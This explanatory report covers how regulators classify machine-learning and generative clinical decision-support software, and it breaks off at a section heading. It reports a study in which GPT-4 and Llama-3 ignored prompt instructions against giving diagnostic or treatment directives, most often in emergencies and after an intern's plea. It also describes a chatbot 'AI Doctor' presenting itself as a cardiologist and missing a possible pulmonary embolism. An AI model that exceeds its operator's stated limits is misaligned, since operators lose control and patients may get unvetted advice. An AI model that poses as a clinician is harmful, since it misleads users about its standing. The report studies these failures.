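# How regulators treat machine-learning clinical decision support, and what changes when its output is free text

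## What is clinical decision-support software, and why does the form of its output matter?

Clinical decision-support software informs a decision, usually a clinician's but sometimes a patient's, about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. The term is broad enough to cover both a pop-up warning that two drugs interact and a program that marks a suspicious shadow on a scan. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, repeats a list from a 2014 federal report that includes computerised alerts, condition-specific order sets, documentation templates and diagnostic support.

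Many of the newer products use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to a large set of past examples and the model then processes new cases. Established machine-learning products have a fixed output, such as a label, a score, a measurement or a marked region, drawn from a set that the maker defined in advance. Generative output is newly composed text, such as a draft report or an answer to a question, and nobody can list its possible forms beforehand. Regulators developed their tests on fixed outputs such as "pneumothorax: yes or no", where an examiner can count right and wrong answers. An examiner can count the errors in four paragraphs of prose only after someone has decided what counts as an error.

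### Three programs for a chest X-ray

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can collapse the lung, and a severe one is an emergency. Radiologists look for it on chest X-rays, and three hypothetical programs might help them. Program A flags a suspected pneumothorax on the X-ray image. Program B turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary for the report. Program C drafts the report from the image.

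The law may treat B differently from A and C because B works only on words a clinician has already written, whereas A and C analyse a medical image, which keeps software within US device law.

That legal line is not the same as the line between fixed and generative output. Program C takes the same input as A and produces the same form of output as B. To a regulator, C is therefore a familiar type of device, one that analyzes images, but the usual tests for such devices cannot score its output directly.

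### When software is a medical device

Whether a program is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and less on its technology. Intended use is the purpose the maker gives the program through claims, labelling and design. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the US statutory definition, which includes an article intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. For example, a model that describes pictures in words is not a device when a company sells it for captioning holiday photographs, but it has a diagnostic purpose when the company sells it to radiologists for describing chest X-rays.

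A maker's disclaimer does not always determine a product's intended use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) ties intended use to "objective intent", and a firm's statements are only one kind of evidence for it. The product's design can also show intent, as can the circumstances in which the firm distributes it, including when the firm knows that people use it for a purpose it never advertised. But if the FDA has already authorised a device for one use, the firm's knowledge that clinicians use it for another is not enough to make that other use an intended one.

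European law has a similar structure but a somewhat different scope. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) expressly includes software in its definition of a medical device, and its list of medical purposes includes monitoring, prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment. It defines intended purpose by the information the manufacturer supplies in the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. That definition does not mention design or circumstances of distribution, which count in the United States. The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. This clearly excludes the word processor in which a radiologist types a report, but it is much harder to apply to general-purpose software that can also interpret the X-ray.

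Some software, like the code that controls an X-ray unit, is a device only as part of a machine. Software that is a device by itself is usually called "software as a medical device". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators, defines this as software that performs a medical purpose "without being part of a hardware medical device". The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* uses that definition. Programs A and C would fit it if a company sold them separately from the X-ray unit. Program B's status is less clear because Congress has removed from the device definition any decision-support software for clinicians that meets four statutory criteria.

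### Who decides, and when

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. Devices are classified by risk, and the class determines how much the maker must show. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, a company using the most common route to market may not distribute a device until it has a letter from the agency finding the device substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

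The European Union has no single agency in that role, and much of the work falls to notified bodies. The European Commission describes a notified body as an organisation that a member state designates to assess whether devices conform to the rules. It is typically a private company, and the manufacturer pays it. For all but the lower-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a notified body's assessment before it can affix the CE mark, which indicates conformity and allows the device to be sold across the EU. Member states, rather than notified bodies, decide case by case whether a product is a device at all, and the Commission can settle the question for the whole Union.

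Both systems also separate review before sale from monitoring after it. Before sale, the assessor examines evidence gathered by the manufacturer, much of it from chosen test cases. After sale, the evidence comes from the device's actual use. US manufacturers must report to the FDA certain malfunctions and any case where their device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury. The European Union requires manufacturers to conduct post-market surveillance, which means collecting and reviewing experience with the device without waiting for complaints.

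Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the incident, and the form of the output affects whether they do. When program A raises a false alarm, the radiologist sees a flag, looks at the film and finds nothing, but if program C leaves a finding out of a draft, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing.

### From image to score

Program A is a classifier. Its developers collect thousands of chest X-rays labeled for whether a pneumothorax was present. The model is a long series of calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure runs batches of images through the model, compares each score with the recorded answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the maker can freeze the weights. The program then gives each new image a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold set by the maker.

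A frozen model that scores the same image twice gives practically the same score both times. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for a meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, describes non-generative models as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them.

To test program A, an examiner compares its flags with a reference standard, the best available determination of what is true in each case. For pneumothorax, this might be the agreed reading of several radiologists, or a CT scan from about the same time. The reference standard is seldom perfect. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, a paper from the FDA's laboratories, point out that even qualified experts annotate the same material differently,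 so anyone who builds a reference standard from expert opinion has to account for that variation.

The result is then summarized by sensitivity, which is the share of cases with the condition that the program flags, and specificity, which is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax by the reference standard. If program A flags 45 of those 50, its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%. If it leaves 893 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is 893/950, or 94%. The other 57 are false alarms, so more than half of its 102 flags are wrong, which is common when a condition is rare. A lower threshold might catch 48 of the 50 but raise 133 false alarms, which would increase sensitivity to 96% and reduce specificity to 86%.

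Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a clinical question. People can debate it because they all count each of the thousand results as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct negative.

### From image to paragraph

Program C has no such list of possible results. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. In a vision-language model the calculation also takes in a numerical encoding of an image. The program picks a token, appends it, and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the text. For an image *x*, the probability of a whole report with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is the product of the steps:

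P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, *x*) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

The same image can produce different text on different runs because many systems draw the next token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. Suppose that after the words "There is" the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. About six runs in ten will continue with something like "no pneumothorax", and the other four with something like "a small pneumothorax". The maker can remove most of this variation by setting the program to always take the most likely token, although tiny numerical differences between computations can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

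It does not make the sentence any more likely to be true, and it does not show the radiologist how uncertain the case is. A classifier could display a score of 0.4 for an equally uncertain case, and the radiologist would see the uncertainty. The draft report may state a finding without qualification whether or not the case is uncertain.

Generated text can also include a finding that is not in the image. This is usually called hallucination, which the FDA describes as erroneous or false content that a model generates in response to a user's prompt. It happens because the model's probabilities reflect relationships among words and pixels across all its training material, and some of those relationships have no bearing on the patient. For example, radiologists often compare an image with an earlier one, so a model trained on their reports can produce "unchanged since the previous examination"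 for a patient who has never had one. The error is hard to catch because the phrase is fluent and typical of radiology reports.

Program A returns a score for pneumothorax on every image because that is its only output. Program C can omit pneumothorax because nothing in its token-by-token procedure requires the text to mention it before the end marker. If the draft doesn't mention it, a reader cannot tell whether the lung looked normal or the draft just left it out. According to Garcia and colleagues, clinicians who assessed Med-Gemini, a family of medical models from Google, sorted its errors into types that included missed findings and hallucinations. Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated for such text only after further decisions about what to count, and measuring its quality requires its own methods.

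If Program B uses a language model, it has the same weaknesses and may drop a finding from the summary or add one. But the radiologist can check B's summary against the few sentences they wrote, while checking C's draft properly means reading the X-ray.

These programs differ mainly in the form of their output, which depends only loosely on the technology behind it. For example, a maker can restrict a generative model to yes-or-no answers, and an examiner can then test it much like program A. But many generative products are built on a foundation model, a large general model often made by another company. The FDA notes that developers typically cannot know everything in the training data of such models, and that the models are not generally intended as medical devices. The company that sells program C may therefore be responsible for a component it did not make and cannot fully inspect.

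### The person reading the output

These programs affect patients only through a clinician, who reads the output and acts, and the output can affect how carefully the clinician looks. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because nothing prompted them to. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting a false flag from program A, and an error of omission by hurrying past an unflagged film and missing a pneumothorax. A single draft from program C can lead to both errors if it includes a false finding and leaves out a real one. The FDA adds that automation bias grows under time pressure, since the user has less chance to weigh other information. A suspected pneumothorax in an emergency department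 is one such situation.

Open-ended output also makes it harder to define a device's intended use, the concept on which device law rests. Program A has a narrow intended use, which is to flag suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A program that can write any sentence about any image has no such natural limit, and its maker may find it hard to guarantee that the text will stay within the use stated on the label. In its 2024 briefing paper, which was for discussion and set no policy, the FDA acknowledged that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output can make its intended use hard to confirm, and that without a well-defined intended use the agency may struggle to assign the device a risk class. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued another discussion paper on generative devices, asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

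## When is decision-support software not a medical device in the United States?

The four criteria that can exclude decision-support software from device law come from section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the 21st Century Cures Act added in 2016. The FDA explained how it interprets them in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which made a small correction to the 6 January version that had replaced the 2022 guidance. The guidance is not binding. The FDA applies it to each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

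Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input data, while criteria 3 and 4 concern its recommendation and whether a clinician can check it. None of the four depends on whether the output is fixed or generative.

### Criterion 1: no images, signals or patterns

Non-device software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as the leads of an electrocardiogram. The FDA reads "medical image" broadly, to include pictures taken for non-medical reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose. A holiday photograph would count if a program examined it for skin cancer.

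A pattern means repeated or sequential measurements. Software that uses a single laboratory glucose result need not be a device, but software that checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar is one. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling. In its examples, a program may use a lung patient's average daily step count without becoming a device, while hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen form a pattern. The 2026 text adds that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider this more a clarification than a change.

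### Criterion 2: medical information

The software must display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. The FDA takes information about a patient to mean the kind that clinicians might discuss with each other or with the patient when making a decision. Well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks and peer-reviewed studies, must support its relevance to that decision.

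A radiologist's written statement that a mammogram shows a suspicious lesion is medical information, but a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine is not, even if the software only matches the variants to approved treatments.

In 2022 the FDA limited this criterion to information that clinicians normally communicate in such conversations, and Gonzalez and Newberger write that nobody could tell what that covered. Under the 2026 text, how commonly clinicians discuss a piece of information no longer determines whether it meets the criterion.

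### Criterion 3: recommendations to a clinician

The software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that makes such recommendations to patients or their carers, including chatbots, therefore remains a device. The FDA also requires that the software inform the clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. A program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart-monitor report and offers the doctor a prioritised list of treatments can meet this requirement. A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm does not, because it gives a specific diagnostic output.

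The largest change from 2022 concerns software that offers only one answer. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single specific output, or a risk score for a specific disease, as failing criterion 3. The FDA has deleted both statements, but it still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails. It now adds that it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

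The FDA gives several examples of software that it would not actively regulate. One predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would still actively regulate the cardiovascular program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not specify how long a time frame would be long enough. The nearest guide is another example of software the FDA would not actively regulate, which estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

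### Criterion 4: a basis the clinician can review

The maker must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, rather than rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users, the patients and the input data. It also recommends a plain-language description of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. A maker may take a different approach if clinicians can still independently review the basis for the recommendations.

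One program that passes lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's data match their criteria, and reports any expected data missing from the record. One that fails uses the patient's record and mammography report to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published summary performance results. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the result.

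The FDA now considers time pressure mainly under criterion 4, because a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review anything. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the agency moved its discussion of automation bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4 and deleted nearly every mention of urgency from criterion 3. The correction of 29 January removed leftover wording on time-critical decisions, but in many examples the FDA still cites both criteria when it classifies urgent software as a device.

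Gonzalez and Newberger think the move has little practical effect because such software was already a device. But it closes a gap in the new policy on single recommendations, which covers only software that fails criterion 3 and meets the other criteria. If urgency counted only under criterion 3, the maker of software that gives a single recommendation for an urgent decision could argue that the policy covered it.

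The 2026 text also relaxes the disclosure requirements for makers. Gonzalez and Newberger describe the 2022 expectations as almost impossible to meet, particularly for companies with proprietary algorithms. The FDA now accepts a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and warns against overloading clinicians with information.

### Enforcement discretion and exclusion

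The FDA still holds that software offering only one recommendation fails criterion 3 and is legally a device, but it has chosen not to enforce the requirements for such software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also says that the agency has not changed how it interprets the statute for single outputs.

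Neither status requires a developer to make a submission to the FDA, but the government can reverse enforcement discretion more easily than exclusion. Exclusion comes from the statute. To bring an excluded function back under device law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must issue a final order, after notice and a comment period, concluding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA can end its enforcement discretion by revising its guidance, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it issued the January revision without asking for comments.

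A company that relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion therefore has less legal security than one whose software meets all four criteria. A hospital should not take either status as a sign of quality, because the FDA has not examined the accuracy of either product.

### The radiology example, applied to programs B and C

One of the FDA's examples of discretion is close to program B. It is software that analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the patient's radiology or pathology report. The summary includes a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, and a clinician should review, revise and finalise it.

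The software meets criterion 1 because its input is the radiologist's words, and criterion 2 because those words are medical information. The specific diagnosis is a problem under criterion 3, but the discretion covers it. The example does not waive criterion 4, so the clinician must still be able to see how the findings and the guideline lead to the diagnosis.

The FDA then describes two variants it would regulate. In one, the software also analyses the image to generate the findings or make measurements. In the other, it reaches its diagnosis using information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. The table applies this reasoning, and some of the FDA's other examples, to programs B and C.

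| Version of the program | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B condenses the radiologist's findings and adds nothing | Not a device, if it meets criterion 4 | The FDA lists patient summaries among outputs that meet criterion 3 |
| B adds the one diagnosis that a guideline supports | Legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce | Discretion for a single clinically appropriate option |
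| B adds a diagnosis from unverifiable sources | Device | The discretion does not extend to such sources |
| B directs an emergency team to treat at once | Device | An urgent directive fails criteria 3 and 4 |
| C drafts the findings from the X-ray | Device | Image analysis fails criterion 1 |

Software can be a medical device even when its input is written, as the emergency version of B shows. The FDA classifies a program as a device if it uses a radiologist's reported findings and other patient information to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. A pneumothorax can be just as urgent, so to keep B outside device law, its maker would have to ensure that it makes no recommendations about immediate treatment.

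Program C would still be a device if it offered alternatives or required a radiologist's signature. The FDA counts software as a device if it produces a prioritised list of possible diagnoses from an image, even though offering a list of options helps software meet criterion 3. The FDA's discretion does not cover Program C either, because it applies only to software that otherwise meets the criteria.

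Software that combines two programs is harder to classify, such as when a language model turns the flags from an FDA-authorised pneumothorax detector into report text. The FDA generally treats the results of an authorised device as medical information when people use the device as its labelling directs, and gives "twelve CAD annotations are present" as an example (CAD is computer-aided detection). On that reading, the writing step might meet criteria 1 and 2 by itself. But in the radiology example, a radiologist comes between the image and the text, and the FDA does not discuss a case in which no person does.

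### Can a language model meet criterion 4?

The FDA does not rule out machine learning under criterion 4. It lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches that a maker might summarise for clinicians, and it asks for adequate background information however complex or proprietary the software is. It gives no example of a language model, so whether one meets the criterion has to be judged by comparison with the examples it does give.

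Program B has a fairly good case for not being a device if its maker keeps its scope narrow. The software could show each recommendation with the finding that prompted it and the relevant passage of a named, dated guideline, and it could report when the findings lack a fact the guideline requires. A radiologist could then check the recommendation much as a kidney specialist could check the FDA's list of treatments for end-stage disease.

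This lets the radiologist review the clinical grounds for the recommendation, but not the calculation that produced it. The FDA seems to want some of both. It says clinicians benefit from clearly understanding how the logic was applied to the patient, and it faulted the mammogram program for hiding the key variables. Asking the language model to explain its recommendation does not fully solve this problem, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what led to the recommendation. The radiologist can check whether a cited guideline supports a diagnosis, but not whether the model would have given the same diagnosis without that guideline.

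The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data behind an algorithm represent their own patients, but a company that builds on a foundation model may not know what data that model was trained on. The company can describe the cases on which it tested its own product, which may be more useful to a radiologist. The FDA does not explain whether that would be enough, or whether the text a model was trained on counts as information the software "utilizes". If it does count, the variant of the radiology example that relies on unverifiable sources could cover most products built on foundation models.

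A program that answers any question about a whole patient record has a much weaker case for meeting criterion 4. Its maker cannot write down the basis for every recommendation in advance, and a clinician would have to search the record to find what an answer left out. An invented statement has no basis to review. A language model can therefore plausibly meet criterion 4 for a bounded task with short, visible inputs and checkable sources, but it is less likely to as the task becomes more open-ended.

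Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends the software to let clinicians do. Experiments on automation bias address whether busy clinicians actually carry out the review.

### The dispute over the 2026 guidance

Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to promote innovation in artificial intelligence, but Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. That is correct, apart from the passing reference to "AI/ML techniques". The FDA does not discuss invented findings, answers that vary between runs, or foundation models, so developers have had to draw their own conclusions from the guidance's examples. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, suggests that some of these examples may affect the growing use of language models for summarising.

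The new policy depends on the phrase "clinically appropriate", which the FDA does not define. Covington notes that developers have been given no method for deciding when a single recommendation qualifies. Makers of software that follows fixed rules can at least decide this beforehand by reading the clinical guideline and finding the situations in which it supports only one option.

Generative software makes it harder to stay within the FDA's enforcement discretion policy. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests either several diagnoses or a single one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". The software must determine, for each patient, whether the alternatives are improbable enough. If a language model names one diagnosis where a careful doctor would consider three, the output is a clinical error and also falls outside the policy. The maker cannot inspect every such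 output in advance, so it cannot be sure that the product always stays within the policy.

The argument for the looser policy is still reasonable. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics of the old reading thought it forced developers to add artificial choices to their tools when guidelines supported one best option. A doctor gains nothing from seeing two inferior antibiotics listed for legal reasons, and the extra options could mislead. Covington says many people thought the FDA's earlier position went further than Congress intended.

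Gonzalez and Newberger accept part of this. They consider the FDA's past oversight of low-risk software too conservative, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Their concern is more persuasive for generative products. The argument about artificial choice holds only if the software has correctly identified the best path, and under enforcement discretion no regulator checks this before the product reaches patients.

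### Rules that apply outside device law

Software that the FDA does not regulate may still fall under rules for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

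HTI-1, ONC's first transparency rule for these products, took effect on 11 March 2024. It covers predictive decision support, which Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition applies whether or not the software is a medical device and whatever form its output takes, so a language model that recommends a diagnosis appears to fit. Developers of certified software do not have to include such tools, but those that do must give users information about them.

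Since January 2025 that information has consisted of 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer validated and monitors it. Developers must also apply risk management to the tools. Much of this overlaps with what the FDA recommends under criterion 4. HTI-1 made it mandatory for certified products, whereas makers of non-device software judge for themselves whether they meet criterion 4.

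ONC has decided to end these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revising seven more, and dropping the model cards. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact. But it still removes the model-card and risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The HTI-1 requirements therefore remain in force in early December 2026, for about three more weeks.

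According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model card requirement. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This seems a strong answer, because those staff need the information before any clinician sees the tool. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

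ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal non-discrimination law. The point about the FDA is weak for decision-support tools inside record systems, because many of them fall outside FDA review, and in January the FDA widened that group.

The non-discrimination rule comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 92.210, a provision that HHS added in 2024, bars health care organisations covered by the act from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these tools include even paper triage flowcharts, provided they bear on clinical decisions. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the tool, not on its maker. The American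 College of Radiology adds that organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools, with a compliance date of 1 May 2025.

Section 92.210 prohibits discrimination through the use of a tool, but it does not require the tool to be accurate. A program that produces fabricated findings equally often for every patient group would not obviously breach it.

The provision appears to remain in force, but it is uncertain how far HHS will enforce it. A federal court vacated parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, and HHS (2026) confirmed in a notice of 2 June that it would not enforce them to the extent they were vacated. The insurance broker Hylant reports that the rule's other provisions still stand. In 2025, the American College of Radiology found the department's enforcement intentions unclear after a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance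 material.

In 2026, HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to, which is how algorithms usually discriminate. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may make it harder to use section 92.210 against a tool that simply performs worse for patients of one race.

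## Is a general-purpose chatbot a medical device when it gives clinical advice?

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. The maker of program B sells it to radiologists for a clinical task, so its intended use is clear. A general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also answers clinical questions, but its maker offers it for almost any task and usually disclaims medical use. A chatbot can therefore give the same advice as a regulated product without any device regulator examining it.

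The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a blog post from the UK's device regulator, says that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes no medical claims. It probably is one if the developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims that people can use it for them. This rule is harder to apply when a company disclaims medical use but its product appears designed for it.

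### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

Under the US rule on intended use, the FDA can consider more than a company's statements. When the agency revised the rule in 2021, it rejected companies' requests that it consider only promotional claims, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) notes that the revision also added the words "design or composition" to the regulation.

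A disclaimer is one of the company's statements, so it counts as evidence of the product's intended use. It is most convincing when the rest of the product is consistent with it, as with a general chatbot that has no health features or health advertising. It is much weaker when the product is plainly meant for diagnosis.

Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, describe a phone app of the second kind. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, from a company in Hong Kong, had an estimated five million or more downloads by June 2024. It first shows a notice that it is no substitute for professional medical advice, then offers an "AI Doctor" that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and introduces itself as a cardiologist or another specialist. When a tester reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the AI Doctor suggested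 jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. It never mentioned pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung.

Freyer and colleagues consider the app a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose. Neither it nor the 15 other health apps they listed had approval in the EU or the United States, although some of the others, such as a note-taking tool, may not have needed it.

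The developer of that app had turned someone else's general model into a medical product. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a seller who intends a different use from the supplier's must provide adequate labelling for the new use. Many people may be in this position. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* counted over 1,000 customised health chatbots in OpenAI's public store, more than half of them with professional titles in their names or descriptions. Those titles are good evidence of their creators' intentions, but weaker evidence of OpenAI's.

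A general model's maker also knows how people use it, and that knowledge can count as evidence of intent. There is an exception for when clinicians put an authorised or exempt device to a new use, but it would not help the maker of an unauthorised chatbot that patients consult.

The FDA might still lose in court. According to a commentary in The National Law Review on an earlier version of the rule, courts had nearly always judged intended use by the maker's promotional claims. A company that consistently disclaims medical use therefore has a real defence, especially if the FDA's main evidence is that customers ignore the disclaimer.

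### Can instructions keep a model within the limits?

A maker could try to support its disclaimer by instructing the model to avoid device-like advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it could support a health care professional's decisions but not replace or direct their judgment. They specifically warned it against giving a diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in a time-critical illness.

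Each model then received three requests in turn. The first asked for preventive care advice about a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the clinical setting). The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The team ran each of the five settings five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each type of request.

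| Request | GPT-4: device-like responses | Llama-3: device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

The zeros for preventive care are based only on the final text. In four cases, Llama-3 began a device-like answer that was then replaced with a refusal, which suggests that a separate filter was checking its output.

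Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their table of selected recommendations, which includes aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

The final version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models gave device-like advice even when the prompt included several examples of acceptable answers. The FDA has since relaxed its policy on single recommendations. It still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, so the emergency answers would still count as device-like.

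The experiment measured outputs, but whether a chatbot is legally a device depends on what its maker intended, so one forbidden answer does not make it one. However, a company that knows its instructions often fail to prevent such answers will find it harder to use those instructions as evidence that it never intended the answers.

These results come from two old models and one method of control, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. Later tests have measured other things, such as how often chatbot answers include medical disclaimers. The research firm EMARKETER reports on a study that found them in 26% of outputs from 2022 models but only 1% of those from 2025 models. The study did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. A warning in a company's terms of use may still help its legal case, but it does not help someone who sees only the answer.

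### Advice to patients

The statutory exclusion covers only advice to health care professionals, so software that advises patients remains a device, although older FDA policies exempt some of it from enforcement. The rationale is that a trained person should review the software's advice before it reaches the patient. A patient usually lacks the training to check a recommendation against a guideline, and may have nobody else to ask.

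The same list of treatment options could therefore count as device output when shown to a patient but not when shown to a doctor. Both groups use public chatbots, which often have no way to distinguish them.

Weissman and colleagues identify a third group of users, bystanders in an emergency. Some of the device-like advice in their experiment was to do what lay rescuers learn to do, such as calling an ambulance, starting CPR or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A chatbot that refused to give this advice would be easier to keep outside device law, but someone could die as a result. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators might set different criteria for bystanders or create a route for authorising "generalized" decision support, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of something so broad.

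### The general wellness policy

The main exemption for consumer health software is the general wellness policy, which the FDA revised on 6 January 2026. *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology, such as lasers, that could cause harm without specific controls.

Some wellness claims concern general health without mentioning disease, such as helping people sleep or manage stress. Others draw on a well-accepted link between a healthy lifestyle and a chronic disease, such as a claim that a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the statute excludes software with the first kind of claim from the definition of a device, while software with the second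 kind relies on enforcement discretion.

The 2026 revision relaxes the rules most for wearables. The FDA had earlier warned the company WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Under the new policy, a non-invasive wearable may estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. Gonzalez and Newberger write that this "guts" the warning letter.

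The policy suits chatbots less well. A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or cite a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers, because the product will not explain why they should see a doctor. The maker of a wristband can write one permitted message and use it every time, but a chatbot's user can ask why, and a helpful answer would probably break all three conditions.

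### ChatGPT Health and Dexcom

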